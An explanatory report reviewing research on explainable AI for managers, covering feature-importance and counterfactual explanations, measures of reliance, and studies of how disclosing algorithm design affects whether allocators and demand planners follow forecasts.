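# Explainable AI for managers: what research has found about trust, decisions and performance

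## What explanations are expected to do for managers

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on methods that let people see how an AI system arrives at its outputs. It aims to help, among others, managers who get recommendations from software about how much stock to order, what price to set, whom to interview or which loan to grant. Such software is a decision-support system, which recommends a decision that a person may accept, change or reject. When the decision concerns staff, using the software is also a form of algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as the use of software, with or without AI, to automate some or all of the tasks that human managers traditionally do.

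A supermarket's ordering software forecasts each week how many crates of soft drink the shop will sell and proposes an order of, say, 160. A store manager who had about 120 in mind can confirm the 160 or override it by typing in another number. Store managers often override such recommendations. In the field experiment behind the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab's *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), they postponed orders that the system recommended, placed orders when it recommended none, and changed the quantities. An explanation is any information that comes with the proposed 160 crates about how or why the system reached that number.

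In this report, a manager is anyone with the authority to accept or override an AI system's recommendation on a firm's behalf. This includes demand planners, loan officers and recruiters, but not warehouse pickers who work at a pace set by a handheld device.

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of algorithmic management, such as drawing up shifts and setting targets. All of the results are based on the managers' own impressions. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan, though the definition includes even software that only collects data on workers. About 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions. But among managers using the tools, 27% said they could not follow the logic of the outputs, and 28% said it was unclear who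 would be accountable for a wrong decision.

### Control over the system, over managers and over staff

Firms often justify explanations as a way to keep the manager in control. "Control" can mean the manager's control over the system, the firm's control over the manager, or the manager's control over staff. An explanation that strengthens one kind of control may have no effect on another, or may weaken it.

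Explanations are expected to help managers control AI systems. For some uses, European law requires a person to oversee the system and prevent harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) identifies four things that person needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. Explanations help mainly with knowledge. They do little for a store manager whose changes head office reverses by default, or for one who has to confirm so many orders that she can't keep paying attention.

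There is a decent case for wanting managers to override models. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* covers a study of stocking decisions in which managers were somewhat more likely to override the model for parts with volatile demand (the odds rose by 5.71%), and those overrides improved the decisions. In field data from a large retailer, summarised in *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, managers improved on the model when historical data were thin or conditions uncertain, but made forecasts worse when they gave in to pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. An explanation meant to give managers control over the system should therefore help them identify which recommendations to override.

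Explanations are expected to serve a different purpose when the firm uses algorithms to control the manager. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms to control labour. In its classification, employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. Most of its cases concern people well below management, but its account of "algorithmic recommending", which it defines as offering suggestions that prompt a worker towards the decision the system's designer prefers, also fits the store manager. One of its examples is a retail technology company that had long relied on its fashion buyers' expertise, then began mining records of past buying decisions for more profitable recommendations.

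Opacity hinders this kind of control. At a telecommunications firm in the same review, salespeople could not see the basis for the system's recommendations and often disagreed with them about which customers to approach. They pretended to comply, and the firm eventually dismissed many of them. Kellogg and colleagues also describe employers who hire "explainers" and "data translators" to persuade staff of the merits of algorithmic outputs. Explanations used for this purpose succeed if staff override the outputs less often.

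The same text on the ordering screen may therefore have two conflicting purposes. If the store manager reads it and orders 160 after all, head office will count that as a success. If the purpose is to give her control over the system, it is a success only if 160 was the better number, or at least if the explanation gave her a fair chance of noticing that it was not. An explanation meets both aims when it prevents bad overrides without discouraging good ones, but a study that reports only a fall in overrides cannot show that this happened.

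Because managers control staff, explanations also matter to workers who never see the screen. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied Amazon's warehouses for two years. Software there tracks each worker's pace, and managers step in based on the resulting numbers. According to research they cite, such scores are grounds for sanctions or dismissal in other warehouses. Workers may want to know why they got a bad score or a bad shift, and the manager is the obvious person to ask. Kellogg and colleagues point out that full automation removes the manager, and with her the chance of an exception. Cheon and Erickson note that, outside platforms such as Uber, most systems still support an employee's decision. Workers therefore usually have someone to ask, though whether she can answer depends partly on the information the system has given her.

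### The expected sequence

Much of the optimism about explanations goes back to a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2017 to 2021. Its aim, which Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, quote, was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, turned much the same idea into a sequence that researchers can test. For the store manager, with the decision and its aftermath spelled out, it runs as follows:

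1. She reads the explanation.
2. She comes to understand the system better. Psychologists call the result a mental model: a working picture of what the system does, and of where it tends to fail.
3. She adjusts her trust, upwards or downwards, to match how good the system is.
4. She follows good recommendations and overrides bad ones.
5. Outcomes improve: fewer empty shelves, less unsold stock.
6. She can answer for the order to her area manager, or to anyone else with a right to ask.

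Hoffman and colleagues present their part of this as a hypothesis, and the order of the steps is open to dispute. In DARPA's model, as *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes it, better performance comes before appropriate trust, presumably because people learn to trust a system by doing well with it. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) reduces two of the leading models to a shorter chain in which explanatory information leads to understanding, and understanding leads to what the user wanted. The second link is the vague one. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, the source of one of the two models, says it often remains unclear how explanations are supposed to deliver what people want from them.

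The chain can break at any step. A busy manager may never open the explanation, may misunderstand it, or may understand it but lack the local knowledge to spot a bad forecast. She may also skip the middle steps and follow the system because it looks more competent when it displays reasons. Experiments with working decision-makers tend to cover only one or two steps. Researchers can log clicks to see whether lenders open an explanation, or compare orders with recommendations to see whether a shop followed them, but they need to measure defects or profit to test step 5.

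Step 6 is partly independent of the other steps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, lists "explain to justify" and "explain to control" as separate purposes, and a manager can use an explanation to justify an order that turned out badly. Understanding still matters, though, because according to Sterz and colleagues, power over the outcome, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A manager who confirms numbers she cannot judge lacks the knowledge, even though her name is on the order.

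### Kinds of explanation

In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) distinguish global explanations, which cover a whole model, from local ones, which cover a single result. They also distinguish models that people can understand directly from black-box models, whose path from input to output users cannot follow. Black-box models therefore need a post hoc explanation, which is computed afterwards.

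A moving average is an interpretable model. If a shop sold 98, 104, 95 and 103 crates in the last four weeks, the forecast is their average, 100. The manager can check the calculation in her head. She can also see what it leaves out, such as next week's promotion, and raise the forecast to account for it.

With a black-box model, the usual substitute is feature importance: a list of how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, takes the contributions from Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

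$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and *f(S)* is the forecast when the model has only the inputs in *S*. The square bracket is the change in the forecast when *i* is added to the group. The fraction is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* are added before *i* when all inputs are added one at a time in random order.

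Suppose the soft-drink model has two inputs, a promotion and a public holiday. It forecasts 100 crates with neither, 130 with the promotion alone, 110 with the holiday alone and 160 with both. With two inputs there are two possible orders, so each weight is one half:

$$\phi_{\text{promotion}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(130-100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(160-110) = 15 + 25 = 40$$

$$\phi_{\text{holiday}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(110-100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(160-130) = 5 + 15 = 20$$

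The contributions add up to 60, exactly the gap between 100 and 160. The screen would show "promotion +40, holiday +20".

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the system to recommend something else. Here it might read, "Without the promotion, the forecast would be 110." According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the construction industry, feature importance can answer "why" questions and counterfactuals "how" questions. If head office cancels the promotion, the forecast drops by 50, not by the 40 shown on the feature-importance screen. The figures differ because the promotion and the holiday together add 20 crates beyond the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley calculation splits those 20 equally between them. A manager who simply subtracted the 40 would order 120 crates, ten more than the model would now forecast.

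Both kinds of explanation describe the model, not the promotion's effect on actual customers. Atf and Lewis warn that post hoc methods generally do not describe causal relationships.

Firms can also provide a form of transparency by disclosing facts about the system as a whole, such as its method (perhaps machine learning on three years of sales), its data, or its objective (such as profit over the season instead of sales this week). TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for smaller German companies, also includes the system's limits and performance figures. None of this explains why the system recommended 160 this week, but a manager who learns that the software is designed for a different goal from hers has good reason to check its recommendations more carefully.

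A written rationale is a prose justification produced by a language model, and it is the easiest kind of explanation to read. In some systems the language model puts feature importance into words, and a sceptical reader can compare the words with the numbers. When the language model made the recommendation itself, the reader has no such numbers to check, and Atf and Lewis cite earlier work showing that the reasoning these models print may not be how they reached their answers. Lukassen and colleagues tested the prose version of SHAP on 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use, with two older language models as judges in place of human readers. The text had scored well on quality in earlier work, but it didn't improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. When the judges guessed how far off a forecast was, they were right 41.7% of the time with the figures alone and 39.2% with the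 prose added, a difference well within chance. The prose did raise their confidence, and a control experiment showed that the mere presence of text caused this. Because the judges were not people, the result is only weak evidence of what managers would do.

### What the studies measure

An explanation can be judged to have worked by any of four different measures. Adherence is the share of recommendations a person follows. Stated trust is the trust they report in a questionnaire. Understanding is whether they can tell how the system behaves, and decision quality is whether their decisions turn out better.

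Two managers can follow AI recommendations equally often and still make decisions of different quality. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and overriding a wrong one always corrects it. A manager who overrides only the 20 wrong ones gets all 100 decisions right. A manager who overrides 20 of the right ones and follows the rest gets 60 right. Both have an adherence rate of 80%, but only the first shows appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Following incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

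Explanations can make people follow an AI's advice more often without helping them tell whether it is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with some experience switched less often and more selectively, in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

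People's trust in an AI system is only loosely connected to whether they follow its advice. They may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the AI's advice, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in how much people followed it. The link between explainability and trust looks even weaker, with a correlation of about 0.2 across the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis pooled.

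Understanding is easy to confuse with the feeling of understanding. Hoffman and colleagues call the feeling "explanation satisfaction" and measure it separately. Asking a manager what the system would recommend if, for example, a planned promotion were cancelled tests understanding better than asking how satisfied they are with the explanation.

Even the quality of a decision depends on how it is measured. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a large field experiment, confirms that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily bring more profit. Most of the evidence on appropriate reliance comes from novices rather than professionals. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them used novices.

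Much of this research started from a worry about under-reliance. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely on an algorithm less than its performance warrants, typically after seeing it make a mistake. By 2019 Logg and colleagues had found the reverse, algorithm appreciation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) treats the two as reactions to different circumstances. Laboratory studies often measure them by the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from her own estimate towards the algorithm's.

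Later work has found aversion in subtler forms. In the pricing experiment of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), most participants adopted the algorithm but then frequently overrode it. They followed between 50% and 79% of its recommendations to charge the high price, and a smaller share of its recommendations to charge the low price that would have punished a rival for undercutting. The paper cites an earlier forecasting experiment in which one visible error significantly reduced reliance on an algorithm, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that demand planners also react more strongly to poor forecasts from AI than to poor forecasts from traditional models, which one of the college's experts attributes to higher expectations of AI. The same planners adjusted less as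 the algorithm improved, which suggests they weren't simply prejudiced against it. Overrides also don't always indicate aversion, since the store manager who cuts 160 crates to 120 may know that the road outside her shop will be closed all week.

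## Store allocation at Tapestry: a readable rule against a machine-learning model

Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators to decide how many units of each product go to each of its shops. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, compared two algorithms that recommended these quantities, a rule allocators could follow and a machine-learning model whose reasoning they could not. Allocators accepted more of the model's recommendations and made better decisions with it.

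The paper's abstract mentions only "a large multinational fashion organization", but Brown identifies it as Tapestry in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT's business school. The study still seems to be a working paper, because MIT's *Research & Publications* page for Kellogg, which includes work from 2026, lists no journal version.

### The two models and the result

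The interpretable model was a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales. If a shop sold $s_1$ units last week, $s_2$ the week before and $s_3$ the week before that, the forecast is

$$\hat{d} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

With made-up weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a shop that sold 11, 6 and 4 bags, counting back from last week, has a forecast of 5.5 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 8.1, or about eight bags. An allocator can see that most of that figure comes from last week's sales. If she remembers that one customer bought five of the 11 bags as corporate gifts, she can replace the 11 with 6, and the forecast falls to 5.6.

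The other model used machine learning. It looked for patterns in 16 weeks of sales and other data such as promotions and holidays, whereas the moving average followed a fixed rule. If this model recommends eight bags, the allocator may well think eight is too many, but she can't point to a step in the calculation that she disagrees with.

Allocators received recommendations from the moving average for half of their decisions and from the machine-learning model for the other half. According to Brown, both models gave recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement. Allocators accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often. Overruling the moving average led to more frequent stockouts, fewer units sold and lower revenue. The abstract and Brown's article report the direction of these effects but not their size, and neither gives the number of allocators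 who took part. The abstract also limits the finding to conditions of "high perceived uncertainty", meaning that the allocators felt unsure about demand.

### Why allocators overruled the model they understood

This result surprised the researchers, who then held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two algorithm developers. They identified two mechanisms from these interviews.

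They call one of them overconfident troubleshooting. When the moving average produced a number that looked wrong, allocators went through the inputs and built a story about how they had led to it. They then overruled the number because of that story. The allocator with the corporate gifts is an example.

Her arithmetic is correct, and anyone can learn to compute a weighted average, but she may be wrong about the customers. Companies may buy gifts every week in December, in which case she has just removed demand that will come back. DeStefano and colleagues define the error as a belief that one understands "the inner workings of complex processes" better than one does, and the complex process here is presumably demand more than the formula. Understanding a model is expected to help a manager spot its bad recommendations. At Tapestry, people seem to have understood the model well and still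 judged its recommendations badly, possibly because a formula they could recompute made the sales behind it look simple too.

The other mechanism is social proof, the tendency to take guidance from what other people do when a situation is unclear. Allocators could not check the machine-learning model's reasoning, but they knew that respected colleagues with knowledge and experience like their own had helped develop and test it, and that reduced their uncertainty.

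### What else differed between the models

The comparison doesn't isolate interpretability, because the two models also used different data. The machine-learning model used more than five times as many weeks of sales, plus information about promotions and holidays that the moving average lacked. An allocator who knows that a promotion starts on Monday has a good reason to overrule a three-week average, but less reason to overrule a model that already includes the promotion. Some allocators may also have thought a three-week average too crude to take seriously, since laboratory work on forecasting has found that simple methods can disappoint their users.

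Shops ran out of stock more often when allocators used the moving average, which suggests that the allocators were not sensibly filling gaps in it. But this inference holds only if the two models were about equally good to begin with. In an invented example, allocators get 68 of 100 decisions right with the moving average and 74 with the machine-learning model. If the moving average would have got 80 right without overrides, the overrides reduced the number of right decisions by 12. If it would have got only 65 right, the overrides added three, and the allocators did worse than with the other model because they started from worse advice.

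Much depends on the claim that the models performed comparably. The abstract reports "a similar level of performance" without saying how the researchers measured it. Brown ties the losses to "situations where" the models performed at similar levels, so the researchers may have set aside situations in which one model was clearly better. The claim needs solid support because a model that uses 16 weeks of sales and a promotions calendar should normally beat one that uses three weeks of sales, and a firm would be unlikely to build the larger model otherwise. Even if the two models matched on average, a moving average might do well in ordinary weeks and badly in the week before a holiday, which is also when an allocator is most likely to step in.

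Past sales are an imperfect test of either model. A shop that received five bags cannot sell a sixth, so its records show five sales whether five customers wanted the bag or fifteen did. If a model recommended eight bags and an allocator cut the number to five, the researchers have to estimate how many of the other three would have sold to judge the recommendation.

Interpretability is even harder to separate from peer involvement, because allocators' colleagues had helped with the model that nobody could read. Separating the two influences would require testing a readable model and an unreadable one, each with and without peer involvement. Tapestry compared only two of those four combinations. In a passage Brown quotes, the researchers credit "the combination of peer involvement" and the fact that allocators could not interrogate the model.

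The interviews help because allocators describe in them why they questioned the moving average's recommendations. But the researchers conducted them to explain a result they already had, and people don't always know why they rejected a number. An interview can show that an allocator was confident, but to show that she was overconfident, the researchers would need evidence that her override did worse than the recommendation, which again raises the question of comparable performance.

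The results could also depend on how the decisions were divided between the two models. If one model handled the steadier products, for example, acceptance could differ for reasons unrelated to either algorithm. Brown reports an even split but not how it was made, and the abstract uses the cautious phrase "was associated with" to link use of the unreadable model to higher acceptance and performance. On this evidence, a firm cannot count on a readable model to win its staff over or improve their decisions. There is much weaker evidence that readability itself lowered acceptance and performance.

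### The same algorithm with different explanations

A later laboratory experiment avoids the biggest of these problems. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had people play a bread shop manager who orders loaves each day before knowing how many customers will come. Participants who received recommendations all got them from the same algorithm, and only the accompanying information differed. The analysis covers 609 people from an online work platform, all college graduates.

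In each of 30 rounds, participants with AI support entered their own order, saw the algorithm's, and chose between the two. One group got the recommendation with only general information about AI. A second group learned the logic behind the algorithm's design. A third saw a decision tree showing, step by step, how the algorithm reached its number. A fourth got both explanations. A fifth got neither, but could watch the algorithm's cumulative profit next to their own. Without being told the range, half of the participants faced fairly steady daily demand of 450 to 550 loaves, and the other half faced demand of 50 to 950.

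The table gives the share of rounds in which people took the algorithm's number.

| Information given in Altintas and colleagues | Steady demand | Volatile demand | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 40.1% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Why it works as it does | 41.7% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| How it computes the order | 29.9% | 46.1% | 39.9% |
| Both why and how | 33.5% | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| Running profit of the algorithm | 41.2% | 54.8% | 48.2% |

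Explaining how the algorithm worked lowered adherence. In a regression controlling for demand and initial trust in AI, adherence fell by about 7 percentage points with the step-by-step explanation alone and by about 9 when the design logic was explained too. Explaining the design logic alone made no detectable difference. The paper calls both decreases significant, but while the larger is reasonably secure, the smaller is borderline (p = 0.074 in a direct comparison).

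Altintas and colleagues attribute the fall to "computational overconfidence", in which people who see how the algorithm computes an order come to believe they can compute a more profitable one themselves. This resembles overconfident troubleshooting, and here neither different inputs nor helpful colleagues can explain the result. Participants had also answered comprehension questions about the explanations, so confusion is an unlikely cause.

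Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm, and following it throughout would have raised profits by about 10% on average. The gain would have been 27% with volatile demand but only 3% with steady demand, so participants facing steady demand lost very little by preferring their own numbers.

The two studies agree less on uncertainty. At Tapestry, the advantage of the unreadable model appeared when allocators felt unsure. Altintas and colleagues think that computational overconfidence is stronger when demand is steady, and the step-by-step explanation did reduce adherence more there (by 10 points, against 4 with volatile demand). For the two explanations together the pattern was reversed, and the regression found no reliable evidence that any explanation's effect depended on demand. Volatile demand made people follow the algorithm more often overall (in 48.3% of rounds,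 against 37.5% with steady demand), even though their trust in it ended a full point lower on a seven-point scale. The paper also cites earlier work by Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) in which people resisted algorithms more as uncertainty rose, so the effect of uncertainty is unsettled.

The experiment tested online participants selling imaginary bread, rather than allocators distributing a season's handbags, and participants had to choose one of two numbers and couldn't pick a number in between. Still, the experiment makes it more likely that some of the Tapestry effect came from readability.

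### What a firm could take from this

Firms sometimes give up some accuracy for a simpler model in the hope that staff will accept it. The Tapestry case is a good reason to test that hope first. A firm could run the two models in different shops for a few weeks and compare sales as well as acceptance. Ideally, staff would leave a random sample of recommendations unchanged, so that the firm could measure how much overrides helped or hurt.

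Involving respected allocators in building and testing a model looks worthwhile whichever model the firm chooses. Nobody at Tapestry tried this with the moving average, but it might have made people more willing to accept that model too. A firm could also show staff the algorithm's running results. In the bread experiment this raised trust, but the increase in adherence over the group given general information was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also recruited the group that saw running profits four months after the others.

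Accepting more recommendations helps only if they are better than what staff would choose themselves. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*, which uses Tapestry as its example, defines algorithmic aversion as a "reluctance of human decision-makers to accept algorithmic recommendations" and leaves out this condition.

The case provides little evidence about a model that is often wrong. If Tapestry launched a bag unlike anything it had sold before, sixteen weeks of sales history might badly mislead the machine-learning model. The allocator cannot inspect the model's reasoning, and the colleagues who vouched for it based their judgment on earlier products. Their endorsement of the model as a whole does not help her decide which of this week's recommendations to reject. Deferring to the model would then lower revenue, even though it raised revenue when the model was good.

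The experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) give reason to doubt that a readable model is a safeguard. They showed 3,800 participants models that behaved identically and differed only in how many inputs they used and whether people could see inside them. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. People with a clear model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Seeing a model's workings did not help people tell good outputs from bad ones in these experiments, where they corrected the model too little, or at Tapestry, where they corrected it too much.

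Experience in the job might have a larger effect. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury argue that experienced people are better at spotting inaccurate predictions but more averse to the algorithm's advice. They expect people with moderate experience to do best. If that holds for allocation, someone with 20 years in handbags may be the most likely to catch a bad recommendation and also the most likely to reject a good one. Which effect matters more would depend on how often the model is wrong.

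## Demand forecasts: telling planners how the algorithm works

At Tapestry, allocators overruled the moving average they could understand more often than the machine-learning model they could not, but the two models also used different data. Four researchers at the University of Cologne removed that difference in an experiment on demand forecasting. They became interested in the question after developing a tool that recommends spare-parts stocks for a large equipment manufacturer. The company decided to show its planners, who use the tool in more than 80 country organisations, how the algorithm works because it expected them to follow the recommendations more closely. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the planners appreciate the transparency, but that it is still unclear whether it makes them follow the advice more.

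The company's reasoning goes back decades, and *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites work from 1988 in support of it. People also say they want transparency. When the Cologne researchers surveyed 450 students in an operations management class, 94.2% wanted algorithmic advice for a managerial task and 94.9% wanted to know how the algorithm worked.

The same class then took part in a small experiment. Students had to pack spare parts for a bicycle repair without exceeding a weight limit. They knew the weight of each of 15 parts and how likely the repair was to need it. An algorithm recommended which parts to pack by ranking them by likelihood per unit of weight and packing from the top of the list, so a 2 kg part with a 20% chance of being needed (10% per kilo) came before a 5 kg part with a 30% chance (6% per kilo). This rule can miss the best selection, but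 the researchers had chosen problems where it didn't. Students who got only the advice adopted it in full 76.9% of the time. Those who also got an explanation of the rule did so 69.3% of the time, and they rated the algorithm as less competent and less reliable.

*Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that, in a forecasting task, people who were given an explanation of a simple but optimal algorithm understood it better but thought less of its advice, used it less and performed worse.

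### The same forecast from an average and a neural network

These results could mean that explanations put people off in general, or that people were unimpressed by these particular algorithms. To find out which, Haubitz and colleagues ran an online experiment in May 2020 with 509 participants who had all passed the comprehension questions at the first attempt. For each of ten products, participants saw a chart of demand over ten periods and forecast demand in the eleventh. They then saw an algorithm's forecast for each product and could revise their own. More accurate final forecasts earned a larger bonus.

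One group learned only that an algorithm had computed the forecasts. A second group learned that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods, and saw the formula. A third learned that it was a neural network, a model that learns its calculation from examples, and received an introduction to such networks and the arithmetic needed to reproduce the forecast. All three groups saw the same forecasts, which was possible because demand fluctuated around a constant level. The average is the best forecast for such data, and a network trained on 100,000 similar demand histories produced the same figures.

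The researchers measured how far people moved towards the algorithm by the weight on advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{first forecast} - \text{final forecast}}{\text{first forecast} - \text{advice}}$$

Suppose a planner first forecasts 800 units, the algorithm advises 1,000, and she settles on 900. The weight she gives the advice is (800 − 900) / (800 − 1,000) = 0.5, because she moved halfway towards it. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 800 and 1 if she had adopted 1,000. The researchers count it as 0 when someone moves away from the advice and as 1 when someone overshoots it.

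| Measure in Haubitz and colleagues | Method undisclosed | Disclosed average | Disclosed neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Mean error of final forecasts (units) | 111.2 | 135.0 | 106.8 |
| "I understood how the algorithm derived its recommendations" (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Complexity for the task (4 = appropriate, lower = too simple) | – | 3.02 | 4.55 |

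Telling people that the algorithm was an average lowered the weight they gave its advice by about 13 percentage points and raised their error, measured as the distance from a product's underlying mean demand, by 21%. Telling them it was a neural network raised the weight by about 6 points, but the small improvement in accuracy could have been due to chance. The algorithm's own forecasts had an error of 66.2, and every group would have done far better by copying them. The group that understood the algorithm best had the largest error, about twice the algorithm's.

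The average weights don't show how participants split between ignoring the advice and adopting it. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) report in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, the journal version of the paper, that participants ignored the advice entirely in 42% of decisions when they knew it was an average, compared with 23% when they knew nothing about the method and 20% when they knew it was a neural network. Many of those who learned about the average evidently dropped the advice altogether rather than giving it slightly less weight.

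### Why the average disappointed people

Altintas and colleagues attributed a similar fall in their bread shop experiment to people's belief that they could compute a better order themselves. The Cologne researchers suggest instead that their participants were disappointed by how simple the algorithm was. They cite a survey in which 42% of respondents thought of an algorithm as a set of mathematical equations and only 14% as a single formula or logic. Someone who expects elaborate mathematics and finds an average may conclude that the advice can't be worth much. Participants who learned about the average did rate its recommendations as less valuable (4.90 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.57 with no disclosure and 5.47 for the network), but the lower rating accounted for less than half of the fall in how much weight they gave the advice.

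Opinions about the right level of complexity also varied within each group, and they predicted well how much weight participants gave the advice. Among people who thought the disclosed algorithm too simple for the task, each further point towards "too simple" was associated with giving the advice about 15 percentage points less weight. Among people who thought it too complex, the rating made no detectable difference. The researchers call this pattern a plateau curve, since the weight rises until the algorithm seems complex enough and then levels off. Once they took these opinions into account, it no longer mattered which of the two algorithms a participant had seen.

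One weakness in this part of the evidence is that participants rated the algorithm's complexity after making their final forecasts. Some may have ignored the advice for another reason and then justified this by calling the algorithm too simple. The experiment that Lehmann and colleagues added for the journal version helps address this problem. They told all participants at the start that demand fluctuated randomly around a constant level, which makes an average a sensible method. They also replaced the neural network with a regression that checks the data for a trend.

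With this information, disclosure no longer did measurable harm. The three groups gave the advice similar weight, and the mean error was 118.1 with the method undisclosed and 121.1 with the disclosed average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who still thought the algorithm too simple continued to discount it. The 2021 paper had concluded that transparency hurts simple algorithms and helps complex ones. In 2022 this was narrowed to the conclusion that disclosure lowers the use of advice when people think the method too simple for the job.

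In the added experiment, even people who were told nothing about the method rated their understanding at 5.05, up from 3.65 in the original experiment. Many had probably guessed that the algorithm used something like an average. If so, the disclosure would have added little, which may explain part of the change. Either way, when the equipment manufacturer tells planners that a tool uses a simple rule, it should also explain why the rule suits the parts they manage.

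People gave more weight to the same forecasts when they were told that a neural network had produced them, although the description of how it worked gave them no evidence that the forecasts were better. A firm might see the same increase in weight even if its neural network forecast less accurately than an average.

The experiments also leave out the main reason for having a planner, which is that planners may know things the algorithm doesn't. Participants had only the ten figures that the algorithm used, and its advice was always the best available forecast, so giving it more weight was always an improvement. At work, planners can have good reason to discount a simple average, and some participants may have brought that habit into an experiment where it could only cost them money.

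### When the planner knows something the algorithm doesn't

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied the situation that the Cologne design excludes, in which a person knows something relevant that the algorithm has no access to. A planner with such private information should depart from the algorithm only when that information matters.

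The researchers suspected that people do something cruder, which they call naïve advice weighting. People take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, and keep the weight the same whether or not they have valuable private information:

$$\text{final forecast} = w \times \text{algorithm's forecast} + (1 - w) \times \text{own forecast}$$

An invented example shows why this goes wrong. An algorithm forecasts demand for 1,000 filters every month, which is correct in an ordinary month. The planner tends to guess 200 too high, so her own forecast is 1,200. One month, a large customer tells her it is about to overhaul its machines and will need 600 extra filters. True demand is now 1,600, but the algorithm still forecasts 1,000, and the planner forecasts 1,800.

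| How she combines the forecasts | Ordinary month (demand 1,000) | Overhaul month (demand 1,600) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.25 on the algorithm | 1,150 | 1,600 |
| Weight of 0.5 | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| Weight of 0.8 | 1,040 | 1,160 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus the 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

No constant weight is right in both months. With a weight of 0.5, she relies on the algorithm too little in the ordinary month and too much in the overhaul month. If an explanation persuaded her to trust the algorithm more, and her weight rose to 0.8, the explanation would count as a success by the Cologne measure. Her error would fall from 100 to 40 in the ordinary month but rise from 200 to 440 in the overhaul month.

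Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They confirmed that people tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight across products, and found that this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. The habit differs from algorithm aversion because the weight may be reasonable on average.

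In their second experiment, the researchers tested what they call feature transparency. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editors' overview of the journal issue for which the study was accepted, describes this as simply telling users which inputs the algorithm considers. Feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box.

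A list of inputs contains much less information than the formula the Cologne participants received, but it is enough to show a planner with private information whether the forecast already accounts for it. If the list includes customers' overhaul schedules, the 600 filters are already in the forecast, and adding them would count them twice. If it contains only past sales, she should add them. She doesn't have to understand how the algorithm combines its inputs, and she doesn't see a formula that she might consider too simple or be tempted to recalculate.

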